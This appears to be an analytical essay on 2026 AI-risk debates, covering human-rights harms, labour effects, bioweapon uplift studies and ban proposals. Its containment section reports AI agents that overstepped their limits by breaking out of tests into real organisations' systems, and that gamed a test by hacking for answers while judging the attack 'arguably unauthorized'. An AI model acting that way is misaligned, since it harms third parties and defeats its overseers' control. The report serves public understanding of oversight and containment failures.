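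Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He welcomed an essay Dario Amodei had published two days earlier urging AI companies to slow down, but wanted governments to act as well. He asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to make those companies report serious incidents, to verify what the companies' systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence, which means a company must look for and prevent possible rights violations by its products. He also asked China and the United States to align their rules, so that companies gain nothing from laxer rules in either country, and called on all UN members to work towards a consensus on governing AI.

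None of these requests is for a ban on developing AI. Türk argued that unchecked development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, and that no company should decide alone which risks everyone else must accept. Unlike Hinton's argument, his doesn't depend on the chance of extinction, because a company that exposes people to serious danger without their consent arguably wrongs them even if no harm results.

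But human rights also give reasons against a ban. An AI system that helped to cure a disease would serve the right to health, and human rights law lets governments restrict privacy when they have a good reason and go no further than necessary. The rights-based case therefore supports strict conditions on AI more easily than it supports a general ban.

Türk's emphasis changed during 2026. In February he called inequity, bias and discrimination the biggest human rights risk from the rapid spread of AI (Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). By 7 September he was telling the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). In the letter a week later he wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives", a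 vaguer phrase that could cover much more than extinction.

### Privacy, equal treatment and life

Cameras and websites have long recorded more about people than anyone had time to look at, but AI software can search all of it. The American company Clearview AI collected photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and its software turned each face into a numerical code. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds pictures with a similar code and shows where they came from. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, which put the collection at more than 30 billion photographs, fined the company €30.5 million. Clearview replied that European privacy law did not apply to it. People can hardly keep themselves out of such a database, because a photograph posted by a friend is enough to put them in it.

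The best-documented case of biased decisions also comes from the Netherlands. The tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the high-scoring ones. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. Over the years, officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them, and the government resigned over the scandal. The model was only part of the cause, because the rules often required parents to repay everything after a small mistake, and officials applied them harshly.

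Removing nationality from such a model would not have been enough to make it fair. Suppose that 5% of both Dutch and foreign applicants cheat, but inspectors check 1% of the Dutch and 10% of the foreigners. They will catch 0.05% of all Dutch applicants and 0.5% of all foreign ones. A model trained on these records would rate foreigners as ten times as likely to cheat, and it could identify them by neighbourhood or income even if the records left out nationality.

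The threat to life is most direct in war. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and choose its own target there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall instead. Both armies already used drones in which AI steers the last stretch of the flight, but a human pilot picks the target first. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

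The evidence that the drone chose its own target is fairly strong, though nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna and detected no radio signals, but they found a small Nvidia computer with stored images of the terrain and code that showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Journalists saw such computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the original report.

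The Red Cross opposes AI weapons that no human supervises. Türk said he was "horrified" by the deaths and backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement (Associated Press of Pakistan's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Some experts answer that a weapon that can see what it is about to hit may spare more civilians than an ordinary shell. The Zaporizhzhia strike cannot settle this, because local officials say Russia was aiming at civilian objects. People had chosen an unlawful target before the drone took off, and a more accurate drone might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. Autonomy did remove one safeguard, because without a radio link nobody could see the student running and call off the attack.

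Neither Clearview nor the Dutch tax administration needed frontier AI, and the computer in the drone costs a few hundred dollars. A ban on superintelligence would have left all three systems legal. Red lines against particular uses fit these harms much better, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 drew one by banning the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases.

### Work and livelihood

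The harm to livelihoods is harder to document, because nobody can identify the jobs that employers would have advertised if AI did not exist. The newest evidence, mostly from the United States, includes some signs that employers are hiring fewer beginners, but few of mass lay-offs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the gap at 16%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people,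 and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in people's place.

The 19% is the gap in employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. If employment in both groups started at 100, the gap could mean that less exposed occupations grew to 105 while exposed ones fell to about 85, or that less exposed occupations grew to about 123 while exposed ones stayed at about 100.

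Brynjolfsson and his co-authors checked several other explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends had begun before generative AI. It was also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused, which seems appropriately cautious.

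Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of UCLA looked for the same damage in unemployment figures and did not find it. Their paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), uses a national household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many graduates enter the job market and an effect of AI should be easiest to see. Unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly.

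Both results can be true. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted in payroll data for an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. A household survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that found sizeable declines among exposed workers and four that found limited effects or other explanations.

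A third estimate, reported in November in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is larger and less certain. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed the trend of 2005 to 2019, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers could have reorganised their offices around it.

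The right to work in international law obliges governments to pursue policies that help people find work, but it does not guarantee anyone a job. Even a proven loss of jobs would therefore not automatically violate anyone's rights. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments, which could protect people's income but would not give a 22-year-old the experience that an entry-level job once provided.

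### The reply to the pause letter

Researchers who studied such harms were among the first to attack the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. The title refers to the idea that these models string words together by probability, without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published on 31 March, agreed with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed that proposal.

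They accused the drafters of ignoring three present harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and power was passing to a few people. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and moderators traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

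Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's language. If people think of a chatbot as a "powerful digital mind", they may blame the chatbot for the damage and forget the company that built it.

The charge of ignoring present harms was partly unfair. The pause letter raised propaganda and job losses, and it asked for liability and watermarks, but it didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. Gebru and her co-authors treated powerful AI as imaginary, which is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company. Their point that builders are responsible for their systems has held up better. OpenAI built those agents and ran the test, so it should answer for what they did.

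They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. Longtermists have an extra reason to fear extinction, because it would prevent countless future lives, but nobody needs that reason if the danger is close. Jacob Coxon warned on leaving Anthropic that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that happened, most of the victims would be people alive today.

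### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics went further and argued that the warnings do harm by diverting attention, money and lawmakers' time from people who need help now to a speculative disaster. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The paper *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* told readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

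*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer threats. The essay argues that even this debate leaves out much of the world, and that wealthy people in rich countries decide which risk comes first, while misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

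In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of this objection that concerns public attention. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in a single style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

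The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if no effect existed, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the results marked † remained significant.

| Rating (scale) | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
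| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would be mostly negative. The only negative figure is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. But the June sample was entirely American and half of the May sample was British, so the June result is weaker evidence about Britain. In every June group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

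Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, at least during the few minutes of an experiment. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. A participant can rate both dangers at 8 out of 10, but a foundation with £10 million cannot give the whole sum to both causes, and a parliamentary committee cannot spend the same afternoon on both extinction and benefit fraud software. Hoes and Gilardi did not study funders, lawmakers or editors, or the effect of years of alarming coverage. Testing the rest of the objection would require comparing budgets and legislative calendars from before and after the 2023 statements.

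The objection also assumes that talk of extinction wins attention, but other research casts doubt on that. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns built on extinction have not mobilised people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that people were more concerned when the messages dealt with closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction thus have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

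### How the camps moved closer in September 2026

Some people had been concerned about both present and future harms from the start. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that in 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind had also signed. When she shared it, Nelson cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones. By March 2026 AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government were jointly calling for urgent regulation because "the harms are already visible". The Elders (2026), a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, published their declaration.

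The larger change came in September 2026, after AI models had escaped from tests and company leaders had begun calling for a slowdown. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, had campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. On the day of Türk's letter, it published *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), in which its director, Evan Greer, said the public could not really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should take them seriously when they call their technology dangerous. Greer demanded strict regulation to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm, and said unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

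Greer sees the executives' self-interest as a reason to keep them from writing the rules, whereas many earlier critics had used it to dismiss their warnings. Greer's inference is better, because a company can be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that mainly hurts its competitors.

Two weeks later, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for the moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The signatories work on subjects such as labour rights, racial justice and education. In the text that Media Rights Agenda published, they complain that AI companies face far weaker rules than drug makers or airlines. Similar groups had once accused the signatories of the 2023 pause letter of alarmism, but these groups now wanted to stop far more than that letter had proposed.

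The two camps can agree on remedies without agreeing on how likely extinction is. An independent inspector with access to a company's models could check them for discrimination and for attempts to escape, and a duty to report incidents would cover both. The camps are more likely to disagree about open models, which anyone can download and run. Greer opposes rules that would undermine open models or entrench the largest companies. People who fear extinction, however, have a strong reason to restrict the most capable open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have a copy.

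## Cyberattacks, pandemics and other threats to public safety

An open model that thousands of people have downloaded is dangerous mainly because a few of those people may be criminals. But in the summer of 2026, AI companies also began to admit that their own models had broken into outside organisations' computers without being told to attack those organisations.

Misuse by people and unauthorised action by AI systems require different remedies. To prevent misuse, a company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and avoid releasing its most dangerous models to the public. To prevent unauthorised action, it has to train its models to respect limits, confine them during tests and monitor what they do. Customer checks do not help if a model acts without authorisation while the developer's own staff are running it, and confining a model during tests does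 not stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded copy.

### Hacking with AI

Criminals were using AI to hack well before 2026. According to Wikipedia, Anthropic revealed in August 2025 that one attacker had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations. In May 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Google had stopped hackers who used AI to exploit a software flaw unknown to defenders.

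A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it called "strikingly capable" at hacking. The company released it only to a small group of trusted organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). It wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had a model as good.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so an outside opinion is useful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. An advance in exploitation alone probably helps attackers more, because they have to exploit flaws to break in, while defenders mostly need to find flaws so that they can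 fix them.

By July, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) in ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, based on the number of unsolved tasks given in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A task counts as solved if any model ever got it right, so the figure reflects what AI can sometimes do more than what it does reliably. OpenAI (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found that the best models can increasingly sustain complex, many-step attacks over long periods.

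Trusted access protects people only until someone publishes a similar model for anyone to download. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters are public, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. With that lag, open models would match Mythos Preview by about November, although they may need longer because Mythos was ahead of the trend. Either way, defenders get months to prepare, but many hospitals and water companies take longer than that to replace old software.

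The Center for AI Safety argues that open models generally favour attackers, partly because users can strip out the safeguards. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, used its own open models to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants "broad access to AI for every defender". His argument is fairly strong for software, which a defender can sometimes repair within hours, but much weaker for biology, since a vaccine takes far longer.

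### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

An AI system that only told experts what they already know about producing dangerous pathogens would add little danger. The greater fear is that AI could enable people without training to produce them too. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform with AI and the internet than with the internet alone.

In a 2024 study, OpenAI gave 100 people written tasks about creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and half were students, and a random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was small, and a good written answer does not show that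 its author could carry out the work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

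The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It also did not test people with some laboratory experience, who may be better at using the advice.

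AI does much better on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, experts answered difficult questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them. The main remaining obstacles for a novice with a good model are evidently laboratory skill, equipment and materials, rather than knowledge. Governments can control some of the materials.

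The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, noted that several companies had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This is a cautious standard, since a company may be unable to rule out a danger whether its tests found one or were too weak to find one.

According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, assessed the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons that Claude Opus 4.6 could help to produce. It rated the risk as "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of weapons and low "but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds. Even a very low risk can matter when the harm is so large. If a model added a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be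 1,000 deaths a year.

Almost nobody disputes that companies should refuse to help with bioweapons. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* reports that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed an open letter against AI-assisted bioweapons. But an agreement among the heads of closed laboratories covers only the models they control, and anyone can remove the refusals from an open model.

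### The containment failures of 2026

A containment failure occurs when an AI system under test reaches computers or networks it was not authorised to use. Four of the largest AI companies disclosed at least one in 2026.

| Company | When it happened | What the models reached | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, accounts on several other services, OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
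| Anthropic | April onwards | Three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July after searching its records |
| Meta | Before August | One company | Meta confirmed it in early August, when the press reported it |
| Google | May | Three companies | Google confirmed it on 18 September after a newspaper asked |

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. Its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored the company's security. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

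OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent going online when it shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff repaired the damaged system and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, it had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

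OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organisations. That is a low rate, about one run in 23,500, but large companies run many tests. In the worst case, Claude took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

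Claude had instructions to attack a fictional target, and Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Meta's case arose from a similar mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's and Meta's models escaped. It also ran Google's, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), so much of the apparent wave of escapes across the industry involves a single supplier.

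Google learned of its incidents in July but disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Willison (2026). The company thought they did not warrant publication because its Gemini model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. By then, Google was one of the few leading laboratories that had not admitted a lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

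### Security failings or signs of catastrophe

LeCun thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. A lot of evidence supports him. Staff misconfigured test environments, ignored an alarm and did not check their records for months. To measure what the models could do, the companies had also switched off safeguards that their customers' versions have. Known damage was limited to repair work and stolen or exposed information. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

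OpenAI's case is harder to explain that way. Its agents were trying to get answers to a test and broke into other companies to find them, which fits Hinton's argument about subgoals. One agent reasoned that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they misunderstood how the test would be marked. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training. Stronger containment would have stopped these agents from getting out, but would not have changed what they tried to do.

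Even among Anthropic's incidents, the models behaved differently. In all four runs of one test, the older Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic sees grounds for "cautious optimism" but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. A company could run one by giving old and new models the same misleading environment on a network that was actually sealed.

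How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on what they expected before. Suppose someone saw a 10% chance that people will eventually lose control of AI. If they thought such incidents were 90% likely in a world heading for loss of control and 60% likely in a world that merely had careless testing, their estimate should rise to about 14%. If they thought the incidents were only 10% likely in the second world, it should rise to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why a security engineer who has seen hundreds of badly configured networks might barely change their estimate, while someone who believed that AI only does what people tell it should change theirs substantially.

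The incidents are strong evidence that capable agents will break rules to finish a task and that leading companies could not reliably confine them, but they are weak evidence about extinction. The agents did not try to harm people or survive an organised effort to stop them, and OpenAI shut the activity down once its staff understood it. The Center for AI Safety replies that capabilities are improving much faster than computer security, which may take years to become good enough. If so, the incidents are still worrying even if they were ordinary security failings, because companies have been trying to eliminate such failings for decades.

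### The scientists' letter and the example of aviation

Signatories of the letter of 13 October 2026 need not choose between these explanations. The letter blames "insufficiently sandboxed environments", according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). A sandbox is a restricted computer environment for running software safely. The scientists reason that more capable models in the same poor sandboxes will do more damage, so developers should improve containment immediately, whatever the models' motives.

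Airgapping, or disconnecting the test computers from the internet, would have prevented all the incidents in the table, since each depended on a connection that staff had overlooked or believed to be safe. But a model that will work online after its release may behave differently when tested offline. Airgapping also protects the public only during testing. A company eventually has to connect a model to the internet to sell it, and by then it needs to know that the model will behave safely.

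For the longer term, the scientists want an international body that sets common containment standards and collects a report of every failure. According to BetaKit, they think these reports must eventually be published for learning and accountability. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had already suggested a similar body, a "technology stability board". The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

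The case for compulsory reporting is strong, and much of it comes from Google's example. A company that can choose which of its incidents to publish will tend to decide against publishing them. In August, before Google's incidents were public, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

A crash in December 1974 showed the aviation industry the value of sharing safety reports. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. Two years later, the United States had a national system for crews to report near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system, removes names from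 the reports and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that crews report promptly.

In tests run by the same firm, Irregular, Claude first broke into a real organisation in April and Gemini did so in May. Nobody noticed the first intrusion until July. If someone had noticed it sooner and reported it to a common registry, Google might have checked its tests in time. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but a company may discover a containment failure only by searching thousands of records. A duty to report such failures would therefore achieve little unless companies also had to search for them.

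Blame can also make it harder to learn from incidents. Under international rules, air accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign liability. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August, in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. Lawyers at other companies have probably noticed, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write down less. The scientists want accountability as well as learning. Aviation handles this conflict by separating confidential reports of near misses from formal investigations of accidents, and an AI registry could do the same.

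Publication also carries a risk that aviation hardly has. A report on a containment failure could show criminals an unrepaired flaw, whereas a report on a badly designed cockpit switch doesn't help anyone to crash a plane. This risk is a good reason to delay publication, but with a fixed deadline to ensure that reports do come out. The registry would also do little about deliberate misuse, because criminals would not report it.

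### Hinton's forecast of a large accident

Hinton expects much worse incidents soon. He told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," according to Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes two separate scenarios, neither of them a nuclear accident: an attack on a power grid that causes a major brownout, and a failure that takes down the financial system for a week. Hinton thinks people could recover from such an event, and that it might frighten governments into acting.

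Hinton's forecast has a deadline of the end of 2027, so it is one of the few in the debate that could soon prove wrong. He did not say how large the failure must be, which makes the forecast harder to judge. It also covers both AI acting on its own and attackers using AI. A failure caused by attackers seems much more likely to come first, because they target power grids and banks, while the agents that escaped in 2026 were looking for test answers.

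For a rough comparison, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 4% a year, and less than 5% for the period between Hinton's interview and the end of 2027. Hinton seems to think a large incident by then is more likely than not. Some of the difference may come from the size of the event, because a brownout of a few hours could fall below both of the panel's thresholds. The panel may also expect most of the risk to come later. But Hinton gave no calculation, and his forecast reads more like an expert's hunch than an estimate.

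Blackouts happen without AI, which makes the forecast harder to check. In 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after a software fault silenced the alarms in a control room. In 2015, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. If a similar blackout happened in 2027, investigators might need weeks to establish whether AI played a decisive part. When Hugging Face detected an intruder in July 2026, it knew the intruder was an AI agent but needed OpenAI to establish whose agent it was.

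TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* notes Hinton's view that regulation may have to wait for a serious incident. Chernobyl, the disaster he chose as his comparison, offers some precedent. After the accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish scientists detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

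## The case for a prohibition and how one would work

People who want to prohibit superintelligence don't expect governments to be able to write new rules after a disaster. Governments could do so after Chernobyl because almost everyone had survived it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group that has also drafted a British law to prohibit superintelligence.

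### The argument and its missing premise

The signatories have never agreed on a single argument for a ban, but most of their reasoning fits this outline:

1. If people lose control of a superintelligence, the harm will be irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be controllable.
3. Competition stops any single company from halting, however worried its staff are.
4. Therefore the law must halt all of them until someone shows that superintelligence is safe.

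Irreversibility matters because societies usually make a dangerous technology safer by learning from its accidents, and they cannot learn from an accident that leaves nobody able to fix anything. The most detailed proposal for a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), relies on this point. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, presented it at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, large cyberattacks or AI-enabled oppression, but not AI systems able to disempower people permanently. They accept that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for this one.

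The premise about control concerns what people know today, so someone who expects researchers to solve the problem can still accept it. Bengio told a meeting held alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. He has since grown more confident that a safe design is possible, but nobody has yet built one and shown that it works. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal makes a much stronger claim than the argument for a ban needs, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

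A national law would not be enough, because competition limits countries as well as companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because governments might be unable to enforce a halt, or the halt might do more harm than it prevents. The argument needs a further premise, that a legal halt would do more good than harm. Scher and colleagues pass over this premise when they write that a 10% chance of extinction "is unacceptable". That may well be true, but it only gives governments a reason to look for a remedy and does not show that a ban is the right one.

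### Reversing the burden of proof

A company can normally build a new product unless a government has grounds to forbid it. Under a prohibition, the company would have to show that its product was safe before building it, and would have to wait if nobody knew whether the product was dangerous.

The United States already regulates medicines roughly this way. Since 1938, drug makers have had to give the government evidence of safety before they sell a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also made them prove that their drugs worked. A safe and effective drug stays off the market if its maker has no evidence. Some patients suffer because good drugs reach them later, but most people accept this in order to keep out bad drugs.

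Draft AI bans contain the same reversal. The full 2025 version of the IASEAI report includes a draft treaty under which anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in September 2026. Under the bill, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer's work had made a model materially better at hacking or manipulating people. A developer who deliberately pursued superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to do good.

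The comparison with medicines has limits. A company tests a new drug on cells, then on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, so a bad surprise hurts few people. Nobody can test a superintelligence on a few dozen people first, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems or from theory, and both could mislead. Drug regulators also let companies make and test a drug before proving it safe to sell. A ban on superintelligence would have to apply earlier, because a system that escapes during testing can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

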